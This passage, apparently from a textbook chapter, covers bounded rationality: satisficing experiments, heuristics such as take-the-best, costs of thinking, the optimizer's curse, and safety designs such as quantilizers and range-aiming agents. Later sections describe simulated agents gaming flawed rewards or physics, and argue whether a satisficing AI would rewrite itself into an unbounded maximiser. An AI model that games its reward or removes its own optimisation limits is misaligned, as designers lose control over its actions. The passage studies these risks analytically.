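In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) tested whether people stop searching once they reach a target. They offered students at New York University a list of money prizes, each written in words as a chain of additions and subtractions. Working out a prize's value took effort, so students had a reason not to check every one. The lists had 10, 20 or 40 prizes, and each prize had three or seven operations. In a version without a time limit, students missed the best prize in 7% of rounds with the shortest, simplest lists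 and in 65% with the longest, hardest ones.

To see how the students searched, the experimenters ran another version with 76 students. In each round a computer picked a random moment within two minutes, and the student received whichever prize she had selected at that moment. She therefore had a reason to keep the best prize found so far selected, and her changes of selection left a record of the search. Students nearly always switched to a higher prize. They tended to stop once they held a prize above a certain value, which Caplin and colleagues estimated for each kind of list:

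| Prizes on the list | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A fixed target of this size correctly describes about 86% of the decisions to stop or go on with simple prizes and about 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Caplin and colleagues also considered whether students had checked every prize but miscalculated. That explanation predicts failure in 44% of rounds with the hardest lists, but students failed in 81%.

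The targets fell when sums were harder, as they should for anyone who weighs effort against gain. They also rose with the length of the list, although an optimiser's targets would not. The students had seen a graph of the prize distribution, so the expected gain from checking one more prize was the same whether 10 or 40 were on the screen. With simple sums, the target was $9.54 for 10 prizes and $15.54 for 40. An optimiser would set the first target if the effort of checking another prize were worth about 37 cents, and the second if it were worth about 8 cents, yet the sums were equally difficult. The pattern makes more sense if students aimed for what they could hope to find. With this distribution, the best of 10 prizes is worth about $11.70 on average, and the best of 40 about $17.10. Caplin and colleagues suggest that students brought a habit from everyday life, where a longer search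 also teaches people what is available.

This supports the part of Simon's remark that links high targets to plentiful good options, but gives less support to the idea that targets fall during an unsuccessful search. A model with a declining target conflicted with 32% of the relevant observations, against 24% for a fixed one, even though lowering the target would have been sensible in the timed version, where a late find was less likely to count. The estimates assume that all students had the same target for a given kind of list, so they could miss changes that went in different directions for different students.

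Outside the laboratory, by contrast, the data strongly suggest that job seekers lower their reservation wage, the lowest wage they will accept, the longer they search. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011) note this in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, and add that standard models of job search imply a constant reservation wage. A round in Caplin's experiment lasted at most two minutes and the students knew the distribution of prizes, whereas a job seeker may search for months in a market she is still learning about. Her reservation wage could fall because rejections have lowered her target, because she has learned that wages are lower than she thought, or because her savings are running out.

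## Heuristics and the cost of thinking

Satisficing limits how many options an agent examines, but the agent still has to judge each one, and judging carefully can take more information and computation than it has. The agent could use a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores some of the available information. Or it could take into account the computation that thinking uses, and think harder only when the improvement justifies using more.

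### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a heuristic for predicting which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more homelessness. It uses yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has rent control. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, set out the steps:

1. If the agent recognises only one of the cities, it picks that one, provided that recognition goes with higher values. If it recognises neither, it guesses.
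2. If it recognises both, it looks up the most valid cue that it has not yet tried.
3. If the cue is "yes" for one city and "no" or unknown for the other, the agent picks the city with the "yes" and stops.
4. Otherwise it goes back to step 2, and it guesses if it runs out of cues.

The validity of a cue is *R*/(*R* + *W*), where *R* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong predictions the cue alone would have made in past cases. In data on 50 American cities, rent control had a validity of 0.90, meaning that when only one city of a pair had rent control, that city had the higher rate of homelessness nine times out of ten.

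Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago does not, so the agent picks Los Angeles after checking one cue. This is correct, since Los Angeles has 10,526 homeless people per million and Chicago has 6,618. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so the agent checks the next cue, a low housing vacancy rate, and correctly picks Chicago. It wrongly picks New York over Chicago because New York has rent control, though New York has only 5,024 homeless people per million. The agent never reaches the one cue that favours Chicago, a shortage of public housing.

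Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a test of take-the-best against two methods that use all six cues. Multiple regression fits a weight to each cue and accounts for correlations between them. The unit-weight method just counts the cues in each city's favour. The researchers let each method learn from half the cities and predict the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best made the most accurate predictions for the second.

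Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) extended the comparison to 20 prediction problems, including house prices, professors' salaries and school drop-out rates. The data sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time, unit weights 69% and regression 68%. These margins are too small to show that take-the-best is generally superior. Surprisingly, though, it did at least as well as the other two methods while ignoring more than two-thirds of the cues. A Bayesian network beat take-the-best by less than three percentage points, but took days of computing to estimate how the cues depended on one another.

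Even the order of the cues can fit a sample too closely. In another test, the task was to use nine cues to judge which of two German cities had more people. Researchers searched the 362,880 possible orders for the one that gave the most accurate answers on half of the cities. On the other half, that order did worse than simply ranking the cues by validity.

### Splitting money equally

Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to divide money among assets for the best balance of average return and risk. An investor using his method needs to know each asset's average return, how much its returns vary and how closely they move with those of every other asset. In practice she estimates all this from past returns, whereas splitting her money equally requires no estimates.

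In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) compared the equal split with fourteen optimising models on seven monthly datasets. Each month, they estimated a model from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by its standard deviation. The table compares the equal split with Markowitz's method, given either perfect hindsight or only past data.

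| Data set | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz with past data | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The optimal portfolio chosen with hindsight does far better than an equal split, but errors in the estimates eliminate that advantage. Although some of the other thirteen models were designed to cope with such errors, none consistently beat the equal split.

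A two-asset example shows how small errors do so much damage. Suppose both assets have a true average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, Markowitz's formula makes the two holdings proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Dividing both by their sum, 0.17, gives holdings of 635% and −535%. The investor borrows the second asset, sells it for more than five times her own capital, and puts the proceeds into the first. Her true expected return is still 8%, but its standard deviation rises from 20% to 26%.

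The investor could wait for better estimates, but that would take centuries. Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that Markowitz's method needs about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat an equal split of 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50 assets. They use the equal split only as a benchmark and do not recommend it as an investment strategy. They conclude that optimisation should do better when the record is long, there are few assets, and the best possible portfolio is much better than the equal split.

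Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023. Again, none of the optimising strategies beat the equal split on every dataset, but more of them beat it on at least one. The result can also depend on the measure. On the shares grouped by size and value, Markowitz's method had a higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split, 0.42 against 0.19. But the risk-free return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio was lower for Markowitz's method, at 0.34% a month against 0.80% for the equal split.

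### Why ignoring information can help

Regression and Markowitz's method failed because the agent knew too little to use their extra complexity. Computing power had little to do with it, since a laptop can run either in a moment. Statisticians explain this by dividing an estimate's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain if the agent could average its estimates over many samples of data. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

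Suppose the shop sells ten products and wants to estimate the average daily sales of each. The true averages differ with a standard deviation of 3, and each product's sales vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 12. If the shop estimates each product separately after *n* days, its estimates have no bias and a variance of 12²/*n* = 144/*n*. It could instead use the average over all ten products as the estimate for each. This ignores real differences between products, which adds a squared bias of 3² = 9, but it uses ten times as much data, so the variance is only 14.4/*n*.

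| Days of data | Squared error, separate estimates | Squared error, one shared estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 12.6 |
| 15 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 9.1 |

For the first two weeks, the shop does better if it treats its products as if they were all alike. After that, this assumption does more harm than good, and its error will stay at 9 or above however much more data the shop collects.

The equal split has no variance because it estimates nothing. Take-the-best estimates only the order of its cues. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) discuss a rule that a shop might use, which assumes that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months has gone for good. The rule probably has a high bias, but it has only one number to estimate. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, they object to the traditional view of heuristics as second-best solutions that trade accuracy for less effort.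 In the shop's table, their objection holds for small samples but fails for large ones.

The structure of the problem matters as well as the amount of data. Suppose the best weights for a set of cues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that each weight exceeds the sum of all the later ones. No combination of later cues can then overturn an earlier one, so take-the-best makes the same choices as the best weighted sum. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this pattern in four of the 20 data sets. When several weaker cues together should outweigh the strongest, as often happens, a weighted sum does better if the agent can estimate the weights.

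An agent therefore needs a way to decide when to use a heuristic. People seem to learn this from feedback. Rieskamp and Otto (2002) asked participants to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy from six cues. Over time, participants' choices moved towards take-the-best when it gave the correct answer in about 90% of cases, and away from it when a weighted sum was correct that often.

### Small worlds

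Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its standard modern form in 1954, called a decision problem a small world when the decision-maker can list in advance every state that matters and every consequence of every act. Roulette is a small world, but running a shop isn't, because the owner can't foresee every event that might matter, as the example of the burst water main showed. Savage described his theory with the proverb "look before you leap", but accepted that people must sometimes leave a decision until it arises.

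Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that expected utility theory restricts AI systems to narrow, small-world applications. He adds that worries about whether such systems share human values may then be less urgent. The theory ranks acts only relative to a list of outcomes and does not cover events missing from the list. But an agent can still calculate expected utilities with an incomplete list, as the shop did when it considered only wet and dry days. An agent designed for a small world may keep acting after the world turns out to be larger, so Naudé's conclusion holds only if someone restricts the agent to settings where its list is complete.

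Advocates of heuristics often recommend them for large worlds, but the contest over 20 data sets is weak evidence for this. The researchers drew the learning and test cases from the same list of cities or schools, so no new kind of event could occur, and the contest tested how well each method coped with scarce data. The investment studies come closer to testing a large world, since the months after the estimates sometimes brought a crash that the earlier months gave no sign of. In a large world, the ranking of the cues can go out of date. For example, take-the-best would still check rent control first after a city repealed it.

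### A price on thinking

A heuristic fixes in advance what the agent will ignore. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, let the amount of thinking vary with what is at stake. Their agent starts with a default policy *p*₀, which gives the probability of each action if the agent doesn't think at all. It then moves to a new policy *p* that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

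Σ *p*(*a*)*U*(*a*) − (1/β) Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)).

The first sum is expected utility, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is zero when the agent keeps its default policy and grows as the agent departs from it. The factor 1/β is the penalty for each unit of divergence, so a higher β means a smaller penalty for thinking.

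At the best policy, the agent gains nothing by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This requires *U*(*a*) − (1/β) log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) to have the same value for every action that the agent might take. Solving for *p*(*a*) gives

*p*(*a*) ∝ *p*₀(*a*) exp(β*U*(*a*)),

where the sign ∝ means that the agent scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that are equally likely by default and have utilities of 1 and 0. At β = 1, it chooses the better action with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 73%. This leaves a utility of 0.62 after subtracting the penalty for thinking, which is the most the agent can get. Always choosing the better action would leave 0.31, because the penalty would be log 2, or 0.69. Not thinking would leave 0.5. At β = 3, the same amount of thinking carries a smaller penalty, and the agent chooses the better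 action 95% of the time. As β grows without limit, the agent approaches perfect rationality.

Habits also affect which action the agent chooses. If its default policy favours the worse action nine times out of ten, the agent picks the better one only 23% of the time at β = 1 and 69% at β = 3, even though its utility function hasn't changed. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from its most frequent choice would wrongly conclude at β = 1 that it prefers the worse action.

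The logarithm in the formula comes from three assumptions about the effort needed to narrow down a set of possibilities. The effort depends only on the probability of what remains, it increases as that probability falls, and the effort of successive steps adds up. Under these assumptions, narrowing eight equally likely candidates to four takes as much effort as narrowing four to two.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search that produces the same probabilities without requiring the agent to calculate them. The agent draws an action at random from its default policy and accepts it with probability exp(β(*U* − *U*\*)), where *U*\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example with β = 3, the agent always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one 5% of the time, so a search takes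 about two draws on average and ends with the better action 95% of the time. This is satisficing with a target that worse options usually, but not always, fail to meet. Because the agent never reasons about its own limits, it also avoids the regress in Stigler's account.

How long the search takes depends on how common good options are, not on how many options there are. Ortega and colleagues ran it on a million policies, far more than an agent could usefully check one by one. Each increase in β raised the chosen policy's utility by less than the one before, while the search effort kept growing.

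The same mathematics can describe distrust of a world model. Here *p*₀ is the agent's probability for each outcome, and the agent values an uncertain prospect at

(1/β) log Σ *p*₀(*x*) exp(β*U*(*x*)).

When β is close to zero, this is ordinary expected utility. A negative β gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and as β approaches negative infinity, only the worst outcome counts. With a 0.4 chance of rain, the shop expects 46 customers from umbrellas and 44 from sunglasses. At β = −0.01, it values umbrellas at 37 and sunglasses at 42, so it orders sunglasses. Using a negative β resembles the cautious rule that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proposed for an agent that suspects all its hypotheses are wrong.

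The model's cost measures information, which is not always a good guide to computing effort. Factorising 82,717 means finding its smaller prime factor among the 61 primes below its square root. The formula assigns this a cost of log 61, the same as for picking a named card from a pack of 61, which takes no arithmetic. Ortega and Braun leave it to later work to relate their cost to the time and memory that algorithms use. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021), a study of decision-making in games, defends the abstraction as convenient for economists but concedes that a psychologist may want to know where the costs arise.

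### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian account for computing time directly. They call an agent bounded optimal if it runs the program that would achieve the highest expected utility on its particular machine and in its particular environment. The standard applies to the program as a whole, so single decisions may be poor if better ones would take too long.

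Suppose the shop has an hour to send its order. One program finds the best possible order in ten hours, and another finds a fairly good one in a minute. The first has what Russell calls calculative rationality, one of four standards that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list, because it would eventually give the right answer. But it would miss the deadline, so the second program is better here. On a machine a thousand times faster, the first would finish in 36 seconds and could become the bounded-optimal choice.

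Russell and Subramanian show how to construct provably bounded-optimal programs for one class of agent designs. For harder cases they define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently complex problems as the best program does on the original machine. They also suggest that the study of bounded optimality could define artificial intelligence as a field, but admit that this claim may not hold up over time.

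Bounded optimality narrows the disagreement between optimisers and advocates of heuristics. Take-the-best could be the best program for a machine with little memory and little data, and choosing it for that reason would be a kind of optimisation. But the designer does this optimising, and her model of the environment may be wrong, as may the model used by the programmer who calculates a search threshold in advance.

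### Can a suitable cost explain anything?

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies a similar idea to people. A researcher states the problem that the mind has to solve, makes assumptions about the available mental operations and the resources each one uses, and works out which strategy would make the best use of them. She then compares this strategy with what people do and revises her assumptions if they don't match. Infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation, so Lieder and Griffiths narrow the candidates by assuming that people use their limited resources well.

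Critics can object that this assumption excludes nothing. If someone refuses good offers every Tuesday, the researcher could suppose there is a large penalty for accepting offers on Tuesdays. Ortega and colleagues concede in a footnote that, mathematically, any behaviour is optimal under some objective.

Researchers must fix the costs of thinking before they look at the behaviour they want to explain. Suppose an agent chooses the better of two equally likely options 73% of the time when they differ in value by 1. This fits β = 1, and the model then predicts 88% when they differ by 2. If the agent still chooses the better option only 73% of the time, the prediction is wrong. The researcher can then make the model fit only by changing β or the default policy, and she needs independent evidence for the change. Researchers could abuse Ortega and Braun's theory here, because it allows both to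 vary when the set of options changes.

Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. If behaviour differs from a resource-rational model's predictions, the researcher may have misjudged the cost of thinking or people may be using their resources badly, and behaviour alone may not show which.

The thinking a decision requires is easier to measure in an artificial agent than in a person. A programmer can count the steps a program takes, halve its computing time and run the same decision again. Naudé reports that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) treated image-recognition networks as agents that maximise utility but are penalised for gathering information. Their predictions of how well 200 such networks would classify images were more than 94% accurate and did not require retraining the networks.

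## What goes wrong when an agent plans with a wrong model

Even the best program for a given machine has to plan with the world model it has. If that model is wrong, plans tend to fail in two ways. Small errors build up over a long forecast, and a search through many plans tends to pick the ones whose value the model overestimates.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose the shop's model predicts the next day correctly 99% of the time, and its errors on different days are independent. The chance that it is right on all of the next 100 days is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of having made no errors falls below one half by the 69th day. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would have a 90% chance of getting all 100 days right.

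The result depends on the errors being independent. If one fact caused them all, so that the forecast was wrong either every day or never, it would be right every day 99% of the time. Being right every day is also a strict standard, since a mistake about day 40 does no harm if nothing in the plan depends on day 40.

Errors in quantities can compound as well as add up. If the model assumes that customer numbers rise by 1% a day when they are flat, tomorrow's forecast is only 1% too high, but the forecast for day 100 is 2.7 times the true figure.

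The usual defence is to plan again every morning from the latest sales figures, so that yesterday's error doesn't carry over into today's starting point. This works for the umbrella order but not for a ten-year lease, which the shop has to sign based on a single long forecast. An agent that discounts the future heavily is also less exposed to the model's errors. With γ = 0.9 a day, the first 22 days carry 90% of the weight in its plans, and the model has an 80% chance of getting all of those days right. But the agent also gives little weight to later benefits.

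### The optimizer's curse

Errors can lead an agent that compares many options to overestimate the one it chooses, even when the plan has only one step. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider an agent whose estimate of each option is right on average. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, it will expect 0.85 on average and get 0. With ten options it will expect 1.54 on average, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

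A short proof shows that the curse does not depend on the normal distribution. The option the agent chooses has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher. The chosen option's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

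The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the agent finds the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are −3, 0 and 3, it finds the best one 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007). The original article gave the first overestimate as 0.22 because of a simulation error.

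The curse arises because the search selects errors that are specific to one option. Errors that affect all options equally do not cause it. If the shop overestimates how many people will be in the street tomorrow, it overestimates sales of both umbrellas and sunglasses, but neither order gains an advantage.

Smith and Winkler recommend that the agent combine each estimate with what it expected beforehand. Suppose the shop believes that suppliers' true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It estimates a familiar supplier at 1.0, with a typical error of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one at 1.5, with a typical error of 2. The shop then applies Bayes' rule, which here means dividing each estimate by 1 plus the square of its typical error. This gives 0.8 for the familiar supplier and 0.3 for the unfamiliar one. The shop should choose the familiar supplier, and if its prior beliefs are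 correct, it will not be disappointed on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the agent is supposed to get these probabilities. An agent with a misspecified model may well have the wrong ones. He proposes a form of satisficing instead, in which the agent sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that could withstand the largest error before falling below it. An option's robustness is

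(estimate − minimum) / typical error.

With a minimum of 0.5, the familiar supplier scores 1 and the unfamiliar one 0.5, so the shop again chooses the familiar supplier. Above a minimum of about 0.83, it chooses the unfamiliar one, because the familiar supplier's predicted result is too close to the minimum. An agent with a high target therefore favors the options it knows least about. The method needs no probabilities, but it still needs a typical error for each option, and a wrong model may misjudge those errors too.

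### How a planner exploits its own model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment from experience, tries out plans in the model and carries out the one that scores best. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model's predictions about it are wrong, and the search selects the highest-scoring plan in either case.

Suppose the shop has tried displaying up to ten umbrellas outside its door. It served 40 customers with no display and two more for each umbrella, so its model predicts 40 customers plus two per umbrella. If it considers only displays of up to ten, it chooses ten and serves 60 customers, as predicted. If it considers up to 30, it chooses 30 and expects 100 customers, but 30 umbrellas block the door and nobody gets in. The model fits all the data from displays of up to ten, and the agent still wants to serve as many customers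 as possible, although a passer-by might conclude that it wanted to keep them out.

An agent can choose a bad plan even when its model is right about almost every plan. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans. For 990 of them, the model's predictions are correct and spread evenly between 40 and 60 customers. The other ten block the door and would bring in no customers, but the model predicts 100 for each. An agent choosing at random would block the door 1% of the time, while one that maximises predicted customers would do so every time. When all the options are worth the same, the optimizer's curse leads only to disappointment, but here the agent also gives up the 60 customers it could have had.

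Simulators provide examples because they are world models written by programmers. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions systems trained to swim or walk in simulated physics that gained free energy from errors in the collision mechanics and numerical approximations. Real physics has no such errors, so the systems could not gain energy this way outside the simulator.

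An agent can correct this kind of mistake by learning from failure. After a day without customers, it can lower its prediction for that plan and try the next one. If it doesn't also lower its predictions for similar plans, it will block the door on ten days before it finds a plan that works. That may be tolerable for a shop, but not when the first failure is irreversible.

### What long goals require of a model

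Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of any agent that is reliable at long tasks must contain a world model, so such an agent can't avoid these problems by doing without one. They call the number of subgoals in a goal its depth, *n*, and the agent's failure rate δ. This rate is relative to the best possible agent, so if that agent would succeed 90% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

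The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability that a leaflet brings in a customer. She tells the agent to hand out 100 leaflets, but first it must choose between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*" for the number that will bring in a customer. The agent achieves its goal if its choice turns out to be correct. She repeats this for every *r* from 0 to 100. A competent agent chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is low and "at most *r*" when *r* is high. If it switches at *r* = 30, then the median number of leaflets that bring in a customer is 30, and the probability for each leaflet is about 0.30.

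An agent with δ = 0.2 may choose the slightly less likely alternative when the two are nearly equal. In this example, it could therefore switch at 29, 30 or 31, which makes the estimate only slightly less accurate.

The general limit on the error, which was about 0.11 in the earlier example with *n* = 51 and δ = 0.2, also works in reverse, and shows what an agent with a poor model can't do. If the agent's choices imply a probability that is far from the truth, it cannot have a low failure rate at great depth. For an event with a true probability of one half and a failure rate of 0.2, the limits are:

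| Error in the probability implied by its choices | Greatest possible depth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 7 |

Beyond these depths, the agent will necessarily exceed the allowed failure rate on at least one goal, though it may still do well on most others.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely each one is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover these probabilities from the agent's choices, even if it always chose perfectly.

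They also tested a simplified version of the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the extracted models. The models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

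### Optimising less

If searching hard for the best plan leads an agent to plans that its model wrongly rates highly, the agent might do better to search less hard. Jessica Taylor developed one version of this idea, the quantilizer, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer, as described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a probability distribution over actions that its designer trusts, such as one that gives each action the probability that a human would take it. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one at random, in proportion to its original probability.

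With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer draws from the top tenth of the trusted distribution. Each action becomes at most ten times as likely as before, because the quantilizer only redistributes the probability of the other nine tenths. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so it also rises at most tenfold. If a human shopkeeper's actions cause $5 of damage a day on average, a quantilizer based on them causes at most $50 a day on average. In general, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution.

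Suppose the shop's trusted distribution gives its 1,000 plans equal probability. The top tenth then consists of the ten plans that block the door and the 90 best of the others. The agent blocks the door 10% of the time, exactly ten times as often as an agent choosing at random, and serves 53 customers on average. Other values of *q* give these results:

| *q* | Chance of blocking the door | Average number of customers |
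|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 54 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 55 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 53 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 48 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 30 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

The best of these values is 0.2, but the agent can't work this out without knowing how many of its plans block the door. According to its model, a lower *q* always looks better. Demski and Garrabrant caution that lowering *q* seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from.

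The agent has to choose at random from the whole top group. If it instead took the best-looking plan nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise, it would block the door about 90% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes a similar point about agents that observe false rewards in some states. An agent that visits every state and then settles in a randomly chosen state with a high observed reward loses little if false rewards are rare, but simpler ways of adding randomness have no comparable guarantee.

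Carey shows that a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance of any strategy when an action can turn out far worse than predicted but only slightly better. If an action can turn out much better than predicted but only slightly worse, either maximising or imitating the trusted distribution has a better guarantee. If there is no limit on how far outcomes can differ from predictions in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

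He also tested quantilizers on three computer tasks, giving each agent a misleading reward and a set of human demonstrations. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the agent trained to maximise this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximising agents on all three tasks. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. However, the guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer, and Carey's programs had to learn an approximate one from a limited number of demonstrations.

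These agents had a wrong reward rather than a wrong world model, but the mathematics is the same because in both cases an action's real value differs from the value the agent calculates. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch rediscovered quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned model.

Repeated decisions weaken the protection. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, and a human would make each one time in ten. A human would cause the disaster once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that applies *q* = 0.1 separately to each choice could make all ten with certainty. Its designer could instead apply *q* once to whole plans, but would then need a trusted distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy in a reasonable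 time.

### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose goal is to bring the expected total of some quantity within a given range, rather than to maximise it. The procedure can handle several quantities at once, but it is easiest to follow with one.

Suppose the shop's owner asks for between 95 and 105 customers in total, on average, over the next two days. The agent proceeds as follows:

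1. For each action open to it today, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still achieve afterwards. Handing out leaflets allows anything from 60 to 90, and holding a sale allows anything from 110 to 160.
2. It picks a candidate action by any rule its designer likes. Say it picks leaflets.
3. If the requested range fits within what the candidate allows, the agent takes that action. Here it doesn't fit, so the agent shifts the range down to 80–90. It then finds an action that misses on the other side, the sale, and shifts the range up to 110–120. Tossing a coin between the two brings the average back to 95–105.
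4. It acts, sees what happens and sets a range for the remaining time.

Suppose the coin selects the sale, which brings in either 40 or 80 customers on the first day with equal probability. The second day can bring in anything from 50 to 100. The agent now aims for 50–60 on the second day, whatever happened on the first. The two-day total will be 90–100 or 130–140, which averages 110–120, as planned.

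The designer can use the free choice in the second step to make the agent more cautious, by having it prefer actions with predictable results or ones close to what a human would do. Dima and colleagues also suggest choosing at random among adequate actions, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

The guarantee assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. If its model is wrong, aiming for a range still offers some protection, but only if the range is realistic. Among the shop's 1,000 plans, an agent aiming for 55–57 customers would choose only from plans that the model predicts correctly, none of which block the door. An agent aiming for 95–105 would find only the ten plans that block the door. If the model leads the owner or the agent to set the target too high, aiming for a range is no safer than maximising.

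### Would a satisficer become a maximiser?

All these designs limit how hard the agent optimises, but an agent that can rewrite its own program might remove the limit. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that only needs its expected utility to reach a set level. If its target is an expected nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. It doesn't need to make more or keep counting them. Armstrong objects that such an agent has no reason not to become a maximiser.

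If the shop's target is 50 customers, for instance, the agent could replace itself with a program that serves as many customers as possible. The agent expects this program to serve more than 50, so the plan passes, because the rule has no penalty for exceeding the target.

The title of Armstrong's post overstates this argument. A satisficer is indifferent between all the plans that meet its target, so it has no reason to prefer becoming a maximiser. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers the plans. The danger is greatest when the target is hard to reach directly and building a maximiser is the first method the agent finds that seems to work. A wrong model adds to the danger because the agent uses it to judge the maximiser, and maximising favours plans whose results the model overestimates. After becoming a maximiser, the agent would still rank outcomes as before, but it would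 no longer stop at one that was good enough.

MIRI answers that maximising may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If handing over control to a maximiser has a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does so with a probability of at most one in 100,000 per decision. Over 100,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one handover could still reach 63%. The answer also assumes that such a step would be bizarre under the distribution, yet human programmers write optimising programs all the time. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

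An upper limit on the goal addresses the objection more directly. A maximiser that serves 160 customers does not satisfy a request for 95 to 105. Dima and colleagues note that in their design, an agent that starts with only a lower limit can also acquire upper limits at later steps, because its ranges shrink. But the limit applies only to the average. The agent could toss a coin between a maximiser that serves 160 customers and a plan that serves 40, and the expected total of 100 would satisfy the request. To prevent this, the designer has to add a safety rule that identifies the maximiser as dangerous, and that rule relies on the same world model as the rest of the plan.

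## Why experience may leave the model wrong

An agent can use a failed plan to correct its model, but its errors may persist despite experience if the model is misspecified, meaning that every hypothesis it considers is false. The agent then settles on the hypothesis that best fits the data, and its own actions determine which data it sees.

### The best-fitting hypothesis

Suppose it rains on half of all days, but the shop considers only two possible chances of rain, 0.3 and 0.6. After 100 days, 50 of them wet, Bayes' rule favours 0.6 by about 800 to 1. More data will make the shop more certain that the chance is 0.6, although it is actually 0.5.

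The weather is the same whatever the shop orders, but many results depend on what the agent does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, therefore measure how badly a hypothesis θ fits by weighting its errors by the agent's own behaviour:

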